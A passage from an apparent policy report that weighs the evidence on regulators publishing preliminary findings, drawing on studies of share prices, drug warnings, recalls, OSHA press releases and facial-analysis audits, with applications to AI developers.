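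Secrecy can hurt investors too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020) describes data on 12,861 formal SEC investigations that closed between 2000 and 2017. In an average year, the SEC was investigating 10% of listed firms, and in most cases the shareholders never found out. According to *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, firms initially disclosed only 19% of investigations. Insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock and made abnormal profits during the undisclosed investigations that later had the worst outcomes.

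When a regulator keeps quiet about a guilty firm, insiders who sell their shares pass some of the eventual loss to the buyers. Part of the fall in share price after an early announcement is therefore a loss that someone would have suffered anyway. If the firm is innocent, the whole fall is damage done by the announcement, unless the price recovers.

### Warning letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes letters telling drug companies that their advertising appears to be misleading. Tipton, Bharadwaj and Robertson (2009) studied 170 of them in *Regulatory Exposure of Deceptive Marketing and Its Impact on Firm Value*. These letters are a good test of publicity because they impose no fine and don't order the company to run corrective advertising. The researchers excluded letters that leaked before the FDA posted them or came out around the same time as other important news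 about the firm.

Share prices fell by an average of 1% over the day a letter was posted and the next day, a loss of $86 million for the median firm. Prices showed no significant further movement, up or down, over the next 100 trading days. Tipton and colleagues also interviewed market analysts, who said they revised their forecasts because a letter could lead to lawsuits, more cautious doctors and fewer prescriptions.

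Share prices fell more when a company was accused of making seriously false claims about a drug's effectiveness, or of aiming misleading promotion at consumers rather than doctors. They did not fall significantly when the accusation was only that it had claimed without good evidence that its drug was better than a competitor's. This suggests that regulators can keep the reaction in proportion by describing a suspected fault precisely. If a regulator writes that a developer exaggerated its chatbot's test scores, that should do less damage than writing that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine.

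A company that depends on a few products in one market can lose far more than the 1% average. The Swiss company Similasan lost 90% of its US sales after an FDA warning letter in September 2023, according to *FDA Warning Letter leads to 90% Loss of Sales for Swiss Company*. That letter concerned manufacturing rather than advertising, and some of the loss may have come from the faults themselves.

### Recalls and rival firms

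Product recalls are harder to interpret because they also cost money to carry out. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined recalls of drugs and cars. They estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall, and that its competitors lost value too.

Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) challenged the part of the study about cars. They reclassified the recalls and used "clean windows" to deal with problems in the original method. Tipton and colleagues cite research suggesting that car recalls are so common that a single announcement has little or no effect on the share price.

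A larger study, *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. It confirms that the recalling firm's share price falls, although the effect varies by industry. Rivals gained in the short term, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman had found that they lost.

Both results are plausible, depending on whether customers blame one company or the whole industry. An AI developer that leaks conversations because of a badly configured server would probably lose customers to its competitors. But if a regulator finds a way to get dangerous instructions out of one chatbot that might also work on others, rivals could lose too.

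Heavy publicity doesn't always produce a measurable fall in share price. Mattel recalled several Chinese-made toys in 2007, and the press covered some of the recalls intensively. NERA, an economics consultancy, found that the cost implied by Mattel's share price was negligible and not statistically different from zero. But the study covered only one company, and random price movements could easily hide a loss of 1% or 2%.

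### What the lost value consists of

When a regulator accuses a firm, the firm's share price can fall because investors expect a fine, the end of a profitable but illegal practice, or a loss of trust among customers and lenders. If a cartel's profits fall because it has to stop overcharging customers, the law is working as intended. The regulator should worry mainly about harm that an innocent firm would also suffer.

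Fines explain little of the fall in share prices. Langus and colleagues attributed between 22% and 34% of the total loss to fines in their 2010 draft, but no more than 8.9% in the 2013 article. They suspect that most of the rest is lost cartel profit. Günster and van Dijk found that fines and legal costs explained only about 25% of the loss, and they attribute the rest to both lower profits and damaged reputations. If Langus and colleagues are right, a firm with no illegal profits to lose should suffer much less than the average loss from a mistaken accusation.

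Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tried more carefully to isolate reputational damage. Until 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing about a case before it ended, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. The researchers started with 83 cases involving listed companies and removed those with leaks, unclear penalties or other confusing news, which left 40.

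Share prices fell by an average of 1.68% over three days. Fines and compensation to customers came to 0.27% of the firms' value, so Armour and colleagues treat the remaining 1.41% as reputational loss. They report that this loss is nearly nine times the size of the fines. It is about five times the size of the fines and compensation combined.

The loss depended on who had been harmed. When a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, its reputational loss was 2.31%. When the victims were outsiders, as with weak controls against money laundering, there was no significant loss, although the fines were slightly larger on average. Armour and colleagues argue that this pattern suggests the losses came from damage to reputation rather than lost profits, since there is no obvious reason why profits from harming outsiders should matter so much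 less. They also found no significant difference in losses when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, but with only 25 cases in that test, they could have missed a fairly large difference.

If AI follows the same pattern, investors would probably punish the developer of a chatbot that leaks medical conversations, because the leak harms the developer's own users. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals mainly harms strangers, so announcing that capability would do less damage to the developer's reputation, even though the danger to the public may be much greater. Investors might still sell if they expected the regulator to restrict the model, but that would reflect lower expected profits rather than a loss of trust.

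All 40 firms had also received a final ruling confirming misconduct, so the 1.41% figure can't show how investors would have reacted to an allegation. They might have sold less because the firm could still be innocent, or more because they didn't yet know how bad the case was.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Event studies need a daily share price, which a privately held developer doesn't have. If an announcement damages such a developer, the effect may appear only when it next raises money, perhaps months later and mixed with the effects of other events. Researchers would have to look for harm elsewhere, such as in lost subscribers or cancelled contracts.

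Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do have share prices, but they also have enormous businesses besides AI models. Suppose a chatbot accounts for 2% of a company's value, and a warning halves what the chatbot is worth. The company's shares should fall 1%, which is within a normal day's variation. A start-up that sells only that chatbot would lose half its value. Langus and colleagues recognise this problem in their sample, since listed firms tend to be large and sell many products.

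Smaller firms seem more vulnerable. Günster and van Dijk found that these firms suffered more from infringement decisions. Armour and colleagues found that smaller firms had larger reputational losses relative to their size, although this result disappeared in some of their checks. Averages from listed companies therefore probably understate the harm a mistaken finding could do to a small AI developer.

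Collecting enough cases will take years, even for listed firms. If there were five announcements and share prices varied by 2% a day, the average price change would have a random error of about 0.9%. Researchers could not reliably detect a one-day fall smaller than about 1.8%. The average one-day fall after the 26 British announcements and the two-day fall after the FDA's letters were both smaller than that.

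## Studies of how the public responds to warnings and recalls

Whether an announcement protects anyone depends on how the product's users respond. A fall in the firm's share price shows only that investors reacted. In the publication formula, users' response largely determines r, the share of the harm that a warning prevents, and part of C, the cost of a mistaken warning. Most of the good measurements of this response come from studies of medicines, where pharmacy records let researchers count users month by month.

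### Do people act on a warning?

The threshold examples assumed that r is 30%. That is probably too high for a typical drug warning.

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, studied 24 warnings that regulators in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US issued between 2009 and 2015. For each warning, they compared prescriptions over the next 11 months with the level expected from the earlier trend. They then subtracted the change in a country that had not issued the warning or, where no country was suitable, the change in an earlier period. After the 20 warnings that did not concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). The four warnings about dosage had no detectable effect.

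This average may understate the effect of a scare that makes headlines. The researchers excluded drugs with another warning or intervention within six months, which probably removed some of the biggest controversies. They also excluded notices that only announced an investigation into a safety concern, which are the closest medical equivalent of early disclosure.

Earlier studies found that responses varied widely. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) screened 1,432 articles and reviewed 49 studies, a third of them about antidepressants. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, monitoring did not increase much or for long. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together usually worked, but only after more than a year or several repetitions. Responses to general cautions varied greatly. People starting a drug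 were more likely to respond than people already taking it, and use fell faster when patients had an alternative. Patients and doctors were largely unaware of the specific recommendations.

The response also seems to depend on what the warning asks people to do. Morrow and colleagues cite a review by Weatherburn and colleagues, which found that British warnings restricting a drug's use changed prescribing by 34%, while those that only told doctors to "be aware" of a risk changed it by 11%. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined prescribing in Scotland after regulators issued two warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. It found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning worked than that the 2009 one did, and linked this to differences in the warnings' design and distribution. However, Morrow and colleagues found no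 significant difference in their own sample between warnings with and without explicit prescribing advice, though 20 warnings may be too few to reveal one.

If these responses are used as rough values of r, the threshold for moderate harm changes a lot.

| Type of warning | Response | Publication threshold |
|---|---|---|
| British warnings that restricted a drug's use | 34% | 55% |
| Original example | 30% | 58% |
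| British "be aware" warnings | 11% | 79% |
| Average of 20 warnings in four countries | 5.8% | 88% |

The table holds C at £5 million, which may understate the case for warnings that few people respond to. If few people respond to a correct warning, few will respond to a mistaken one either. If C falls in proportion to the response, to about £1 million in the last row, the threshold returns to 58%. A weak response is therefore not much of a reason to withhold a warning. A response from the wrong people is a stronger reason, because the warning then does damage without preventing harm.

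Recalls usually require more effort from the public than warnings do. US owners have had about two-thirds of recalled cars repaired, according to figures the Government Accountability Office published in 2011. For other consumer goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported at a 2017 workshop that firms had corrected 65% of recalled items, mostly in shops and warehouses, but only 6% of those in people's homes. The 6% figure probably understates how many dangerous items went out of use, since someone who hears that a cheap toaster is dangerous may just throw it away.

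Leaving a chatbot takes minutes and often costs nothing, so warnings about AI could have a larger effect than toaster recalls. But if the public behaves as it does with medicines, a warning will deter new users more than existing ones, who have habits and saved conversations. That would be a problem if the fault is a data leak, because existing users have the most to lose. Some users may also look for ways around a regulator's restrictions, as people did when Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023.

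### Do they avoid the right product?

In 2007, US regulators recalled an unusually large number of children's toys, mostly because they contained lead. Almost all the toys with too much lead came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) uses monthly sales data on toys for infants and preschool children to study how parents responded.

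Christmas sales fell by about 30% in the categories in which a manufacturer had recalled a toy. Manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% less than in 2005. Parents were avoiding toys that had not been recalled, since 78% of the recalled toys were already off sale when the recall came and shops removed the rest.

It is hard to say how much of this fall in sales was a mistake. Many manufacturers made their toys in China, so a parent could reasonably suspect that others had used the same paint. In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. The 25% figure is also uncertain because toy fashions change every year, making it hard to know what sales would have been without the recalls. The economy doesn't seem to explain the fall, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover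 Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012), the later version of the paper, counts 212 recalls instead of 276, but it also finds large losses for manufacturers that had no recalls.

Parents did not seem to avoid a manufacturer's other products after a recall. Firms with recalls did better in their unaffected categories than firms with none. Parents may have thought that lead paint on a toy train was no reason to distrust the same company's plastic rattle, or they may not have known which company made which toy. Someone avoiding Mattel, for example, might have bought a Fisher-Price toy without realising that Mattel made it. Sales in these other categories may help explain why NERA found no measurable fall in Mattel's share price.

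AI users have the same difficulty. A student may not know which company's model runs a homework app, so a warning that names only the model will not reach them. Other people may abandon the developer's best-known chatbot even if it runs a newer version without the fault. A useful warning would therefore list the affected products and versions. Often only the developer knows which companies have built products on its model, so the regulator has good reason to contact it before publishing, even if it can give only a day's notice. Those companies can also protect users who never see the warning, by replacing the model in their products.

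Losses to sound products count against publication whether or not the finding is right. If the warning causes a spillover loss of S, that amount has to come off the benefit of a correct warning and go onto the cost of a wrong one. The regulator should then publish when

p × (B − S) > (1 − p) × (C + S), which is the same as p > (C + S) / (B + C).

In the moderate-harm example, a spillover loss of £1 million raises the threshold from 58% to 70%. If S is larger than B, the regulator should not publish even a finding it is sure of, at least until it can describe the affected product more precisely.

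### The dispute over antidepressants

Spillover can also affect people who need the product. In 2003 and 2004, the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

The agency had good reason to worry. It had commissioned experts to reclassify the reports of harm from 23 randomised trials without knowing which patients had taken the drug (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most trials had excluded patients who were already suicidal.

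*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used insurance records from 11 American health plans to compare antidepressant use and suicidal behaviour at the end of 2006 with the levels predicted from earlier trends.

| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% | No change |
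| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% | No change |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | No significant change | No change |

The FDA didn't extend its warning to young adults until May 2007, so the fall among people aged 18 to 29 was already a spillover. The warning never covered older adults.

Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts and concluded that the warnings may have led to more attempts by leaving depression untreated. The increase amounts to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people, which is less alarming than the percentages sound.

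*Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (The BMJ, 2014) summarises seven letters criticising the proxy measure. Olfson and Schoenbaum doubted its validity, and Barber, Azrael and Miller said other evidence showed no increase in suicide attempts or deaths among young people.

Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, conceded that the measure captured only 30% to 60% of suicide attempts in three health systems with reliable records. But 62% to 80% of the poisonings it counted among adolescents were deliberate overdoses. They argued that missing some attempts would make a change harder to detect but would not create a false one. This is right as long as the share missed stays about the same over time.

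Spielmans and colleagues also say that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. It fell by 0.7 points among adolescents, but by 1.2 among young adults. They find it illogical that fewer antidepressant prescriptions would lead to more poisonings by psychotropic drugs. However, most such poisonings involve tranquillisers, which weakens their objection.

A systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), supported Lu and colleagues. It found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Several showed large reductions in mental health care after the warnings, followed by increases in poisonings and suicide deaths. Soumerai worked on both the review and the original study, so the review isn't entirely independent support. But Spielmans and colleagues cite more recent American data in which suicides and suicide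 attempts among young people rose along with prescriptions.

The evidence that the warnings reduced antidepressant use is strong, but it is much less clear that the reduction caused suicide attempts. The warnings also seem to have failed in their main purpose, to make doctors monitor young patients more closely. Only one study in the 2024 review measured this, and it found no increase in monitoring. AI regulators might face a similar problem if they advise people to keep using a chatbot but check its medical answers. Some people will stop using it, others will carry on as before, and perhaps only a few will check.

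In the American health plans, antidepressant use had not returned to its earlier level seven years after the first warning. But *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found only temporary changes in use of the most common type of antidepressant in the Netherlands and Britain, where its use doubled between 2000 and 2010.

More than two decades after the first warnings, the question of whether antidepressants increase suicide risk is still open, so a regulator that waited for certainty would still not have issued a warning. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, argues that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger people. In the same month, October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator announced new safety information for patients after a major review, which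 it describes as involving patients, families and independent experts (MHRA, 2026).

### Varenicline and the slow return of users

The stop-smoking drug varenicline offers a clearer example of a finding that later evidence did not support. The FDA approved the drug in 2006 and published its first notice about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in people taking it on 20 November 2007. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. A large randomised trial published in June 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

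*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) counted patients in the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans.

| Point in time | Patients using varenicline that quarter |
|---|---|
| Early 2008, when the advisory came out | 32,581 |
| A year later | 10,182 |
| Mid-2009, when the FDA added the boxed warning | 10,980 |
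| A year later | 8,946 |
| Early 2014, the lowest point | 5,990 |
| Mid-2016, when the trial came out | 9,251 |
| A year later | 13,199 |
| Late 2018 | 18,909 |

Most of the fall came before the boxed warning. A 69% drop followed the preliminary advisory within a year, and only another 19% followed the stronger, more formal warning. If this pattern is typical, a regulator can't limit the damage from an uncertain finding by withholding its most severe label.

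But the FDA's advisory was only one cause of the drop. Newspaper stories in 2008 accused the veterans' system of experimenting on traumatised soldiers, and a congressional committee held a hearing whose title referred to varenicline as a "Suicide-Inducing Drug". The system then issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess patients' suicide risk before prescribing varenicline. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38% over the same year. That figure is probably closer to the effect of the advisory and ordinary press coverage alone.

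The difference between the two systems matters for AI because many people use it through an employer, a school or a hospital. A cautious institution might ban a product for everyone after a warning that would have put off only a third of individual users. It might also be slow to reverse the ban.

Two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, veterans' use of varenicline was still only 58% of its peak. Medicaid prescriptions passed their 2008 level, but the programme had expanded to cover many more people from 2014. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* found that prescriptions had been rising before the FDA dropped the warning in December 2016, and that the trend flattened afterwards. Removing the warning may therefore have had little effect. Doctors who read the trial had already had six months to change their minds, and others may never have noticed that the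 warning was gone.

To gauge the harm from the mistake, Desai and colleagues estimated that the veterans' system would have treated 411,712 more patients with varenicline between 2009 and 2016 if use had stayed at its 2008 level. They assumed that about 5% of those patients, or 20,544 people, would have stopped smoking as a result, and that 454 of the people who kept smoking died because of it. They admit that readers might consider this speculative. They took the quitting and death rates from other groups of patients, and a British study found no difference in deaths over two years between users of varenicline and users of nicotine replacement.

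*Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* reports that US prescriptions fell by 76% between late 2007 and early 2014, and cites an estimate of 17,000 avoidable deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Scaling up the veterans' figure to match the national fall in prescriptions gives only about 6,500 a year, so the higher estimate depends on much more pessimistic assumptions. Even the lower figure suggests that the deaths caused by a false alarm about a useful product can be a greater harm than the manufacturer's lost sales.

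Part of the loss depends on what people use instead. In the year after the advisory, the number of veterans using nicotine replacement rose by 17,901, while the number using varenicline fell by 22,399. Even if the entire increase came from varenicline users who switched, thousands of smokers were left with neither treatment, and those who switched were using a less effective one. A warning about an AI model could likewise send users to a competitor that nobody has tested as thoroughly. If the competitor has the same fault, r is lower than one would estimate from the number of departing users. Users may also have left a sound model for a more dangerous one.

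### Spanish cucumbers

Varenicline remained under suspicion for almost nine years. During the 2011 European *E. coli* outbreak, officials corrected their mistake in five days, but the mistake still did a lot of damage.

In May 2011, hospitals in northern Germany were filling with patients from an *E. coli* outbreak that killed more than 50 people. On 26 May, Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. On 31 May, it said that further tests had found a different strain from the one making people ill. German authorities identified sprouted seeds as the source on 10 June.

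Spanish exporters estimated their losses at about €200 million a week. Early in June, after the correction, Russia banned fresh vegetables from the entire EU, and it relaxed the ban only later that summer. The EU set up a €210 million fund for vegetable growers in all its member states. How quickly shoppers regained confidence made little difference to most growers, because they couldn't store cucumbers until demand returned.

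The authority's first test correctly found that the cucumbers carried harmful bacteria, but it was a mistake to link them to the outbreak before identifying the strain. A day earlier, federal agencies had advised people in northern Germany not to eat raw cucumbers, tomatoes or lettuce from any source, so the announcement gave no extra protection to those already following that advice. Naming Spain could have helped people elsewhere, and it might have saved lives if the suspicion had been right.

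AI regulators could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose investigators looking into a wave of fraud find that a particular model will write convincing scam messages. That finding may be correct even if the criminals used another model. A regulator could publish the finding at once and wait a few days for evidence of which model the criminals used before blaming this one for the crimes.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

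Simmons and Sutter's 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 linked more false alarms to more deaths and injuries. Expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher when an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect was about as large as that of warning time. Forecasters therefore could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms. The study was a comparison of different areas, not an experiment, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result.

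LeClerc and Joslyn tested the idea experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, after seeing a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the computer recommended salt on nights that turned out too warm for ice.

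In an experiment using forecasts of freezing, very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. This suggests that regulators should state how confident they are in their preliminary findings. But the participants made many similar decisions and soon learned the result of each, whereas a member of the public might see one warning about AI in a year and would have little chance to learn what a regulator means by "60% likely".

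People lose trust in this way only if they find out that the alarm was false. A town knows within an hour or so that no tornado has come. Nobody can tell that a suicide warning on a drug is wrong until researchers have run a trial, which may be why Dusetzina found that repeated warnings tended to work better rather than worse. Many AI warnings will be more like the drug warning. If a regulator warns that a model could help someone build a weapon, and nobody builds one, the public can't tell whether the warning was false or worked. The regulator may keep its credibility, but the developer can't point to an obvious event in its defence.

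### Do people notice "preliminary", and do corrections work?

Regulators rely on cautious wording to protect firms they have not yet found guilty, but the public often doesn't see that wording. The FDA's evidence on antidepressants mostly concerned suicidal thoughts and was, according to Lu and colleagues, inconclusive, yet a *Washington Post* headline read "FDA confirms antidepressants raise children's suicide risk". Officials can also misstate a warning. Pies notes that the current US health secretary told Congress that the boxed warning covers "homicidal behavior", which it doesn't.

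Even when readers see a qualification, it may not help the firm much. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about individuals. A headline that asked whether someone had links to the Mafia harmed the person's image almost as much as one that stated it as fact. Even a denial left a slightly worse impression than a neutral headline. An official statement that a finding is provisional differs from a headline that asks a question, and readers might take more notice of a careful explanation. Still, these results give regulators little reason to assume that the word "alleged" will prevent damage.

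Corrections have similar limits. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did this less when the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

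Thorson found in *Belief Echoes* (2016) that a false accusation against a politician continued to lower readers' opinion of the politician after it was corrected, even among readers who accepted that it was false. Similarly, customers of a cleared firm may know that the regulator dropped its case and still feel uneasy about the product.

Corrections also tend to get less attention than the original claim. In the dispute over Lu and colleagues' study, for example, the article attracted some of the most online attention the BMJ had ever recorded, far more than letters to the journal ever get. Peter Doshi, an associate editor at the journal, asked how anyone can "unsound" an unnecessary alarm, but had no answer.

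Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that a regulator that clears a chatbot of leaking conversations should say what did leak them, if it knows. If the regulator says only "We have closed our investigation", the chatbot remains the only explanation readers have heard. Adding "A browser extension was copying the conversations, and here is how to remove it" replaces that explanation and gives users something to do.

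## Studies of how firms respond to being named

Even an announcement the public ignores can prevent harm if firms respond to it. The named firm may fix the fault, and other firms may check their own products for fear of being named next. But firms may also tell the regulator less.

### Unsafe workplaces in the newspaper

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, can inspect only a small share of workplaces. In 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1%. In May 2009 OSHA's head office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who headed the agency in 2010, called the practice "regulation by shaming".

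*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cut-off to study how the publicity affected other employers. A firm with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was far more likely to appear in the newspaper. If employers near the first firm then behave better than employers near the second, the publicity is probably the reason.

*Regulation by Shaming* (2017), Johnson's draft of the paper, compares employers near firms just above and just below the cut-off for a press release. Over the next three years, employers in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of a firm just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations at inspections than those near a firm just below it. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations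 for each press release, a 73% fall from the average of 2.36. Violations by employers in other sectors did not change at any distance.

Penalties did not bunch on either side of the cut-off, which suggests that inspectors did not bias the comparison by setting penalties just high enough to get the worst firms into the newspaper. Employers couldn't aim to stay just below the cut-off, because OSHA had not told them about the rule. Before 2009, a $40,000 penalty had no such effect in regions that did not yet use the rule.

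Serious accidents also seem to have fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Employers near a firm just above the cut-off had 47% fewer accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. Even if every press release had prevented all such accidents nearby, a 26-percentage-point rise in the probability of a release could hardly have produced a fall that large, so part of it is probably due to chance.

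An inspection reduces violations at later inspections of the same workplace by 28% to 48%, according to research that Johnson cites. A press release about a neighbour therefore seems to reduce violations more than an inspection does. Johnson calculated in the 2017 draft that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match one press release, but raised the number to 210 in the published paper. The draft counted only employers within 5 kilometres, whereas Johnson (2022), in a talk on the same study, described improvements up to 50 kilometres away. That probably accounts for most of the difference. Press releases can't replace inspections, however, because OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it has anything to publicise.

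*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that bad publicity about one employer led others to improve safety where trade unions were strong but not where they were weak. The most likely explanation is that the publicity helps workers demand safer conditions. Chatbot users have no union, so publicity about one developer may put less pressure on the others. Large business customers might be able to apply similar pressure if they can easily switch to another model.

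OSHA press releases that named no one might warn the public just as well, as two lawyers argued in EHS Today's *Hot Off the Press* (2011), but they would probably deter violations less. Johnson found that violations of rules the press release didn't mention fell at least as much as violations of those it did, so employers don't seem to have used the releases as a list of faults to check for. They seem instead to have feared for their own reputations, which an anonymous announcement would threaten much less.

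### Were OSHA's findings preliminary?

OSHA issued its press releases at the same time as its citations, which are formal accusations that an employer can contest. One employers' lawyer compares a citation to a criminal indictment, according to Open Casebook's *Challenging citations*. In April 2009, OSHA proposed penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. In December 2011, the US Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, announced 61 violations at another poultry plant and quoted an official who said the failures showed "a lack of regard for employees' well-being". The release mentioned near the end that the company had 15 business days to contest the findings before an independent commission.

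The study is therefore a close parallel to early disclosure about AI. The main difference is that OSHA's preliminary findings were probably more reliable than the first test of an AI model would be, because an inspector can see a missing guardrail. Employers contested citations 10.7% of the time in the 2011 financial year, according to the Daily Labor Report's *OSHA Citation Appeals Up 62 Percent* (2012). The rate was probably higher among the firms in the press releases, which had much more money at stake. The lawyers in EHS Today complained, without giving a number, that OSHA regularly published claims that turned out to be wrong and never issued a release to correct them.

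OSHA has not used the policy consistently. By August 2017 it had virtually stopped issuing press releases about enforcement, according to *The OSHA blaming and shaming game* (2017), a survey of expert opinion by the safety magazine ISHN. More recently, the US Department of Labor (2025) publicised proposed penalties of over $700,000 against a Florida roofing contractor. If employers improve because they fear publicity, the improvement may fade when OSHA stops publicising enforcement.

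### Would a later announcement deter as well?

OSHA issued all of its releases before its decisions were final, so Johnson's study can't show whether later releases would have worked as well. Compliance improved immediately and stayed better for at least three years. If OSHA had waited 15 business days, it would have known which employers were contesting their citations and could have publicised the rest as final. The delay would have lost about 2% of the three years of better compliance. But employers could then have postponed the publicity by contesting, and more of them probably would have.

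The delay matters more when a case takes years, as the European Commission's cases against X and Meta have. In the meantime, other developers would have less reason to check their models, and by the time of the decision they might have replaced them with new ones that have the same fault.

Final decisions deter other firms. Johnson cites research by Shimshack and Ward, who found that American environmental inspections substantially reduced violations across the state when they led to a fine, but had no detectable effect when they didn't. This suggests that news of a regulator looking at a firm may deter very little on its own. Final decisions can also damage a firm's reputation. The British firms studied by Armour and colleagues lost value even though regulators had said nothing until the cases were over. If deterrence is the only reason to publish and a decision is a few weeks away, the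 regulator should probably wait.

### A test of face-analysis software

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named.

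In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, such as those for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | In Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
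| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The three companies in Gender Shades improved substantially, but in 2018 the other two performed about as badly as those three had in 2017. Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades, but its software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Unlike the employers in Johnson's study, firms in this market did not reliably fix their own products after bad publicity about a competitor.

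But nobody measured Amazon's and Kairos's software in 2017, so both companies may have improved as much as the named companies did, from a worse starting point. A similar study of today's chatbots would have to test every product before naming any of them. It would also need a comparison group of developers it did not name, because developers update their models so often that some faults disappear without publicity.

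The companies may also have fixed only what the researchers measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A chatbot developer might similarly block the exact question a regulator publicised but let the chatbot still answer close variants.

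Amazon called the 2019 paper misleading. The company argued that classifying faces is a different task from matching them and that its own tests gave different results, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. The tasks are different, but that doesn't excuse mistakes in classification. Amazon also complained that the paper did not make clear what confidence score an answer needed to count, and said that an updated version of the software worked equally well for all ethnicities, VentureBeat reports.

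The objection about confidence matters more. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in Raji and Buolamwini's. A regulator that shows a developer its method before publishing can settle a dispute like this privately, or at least report both figures.

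### Does private notice get faults fixed?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and told them when the public version would come out. The *New York Times* reported the results 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. IBM already had results from an improved version of its system to present when the study came out, and released that version 66 days after the notice. Microsoft and Megvii released their improved versions after 189 and 190 days.

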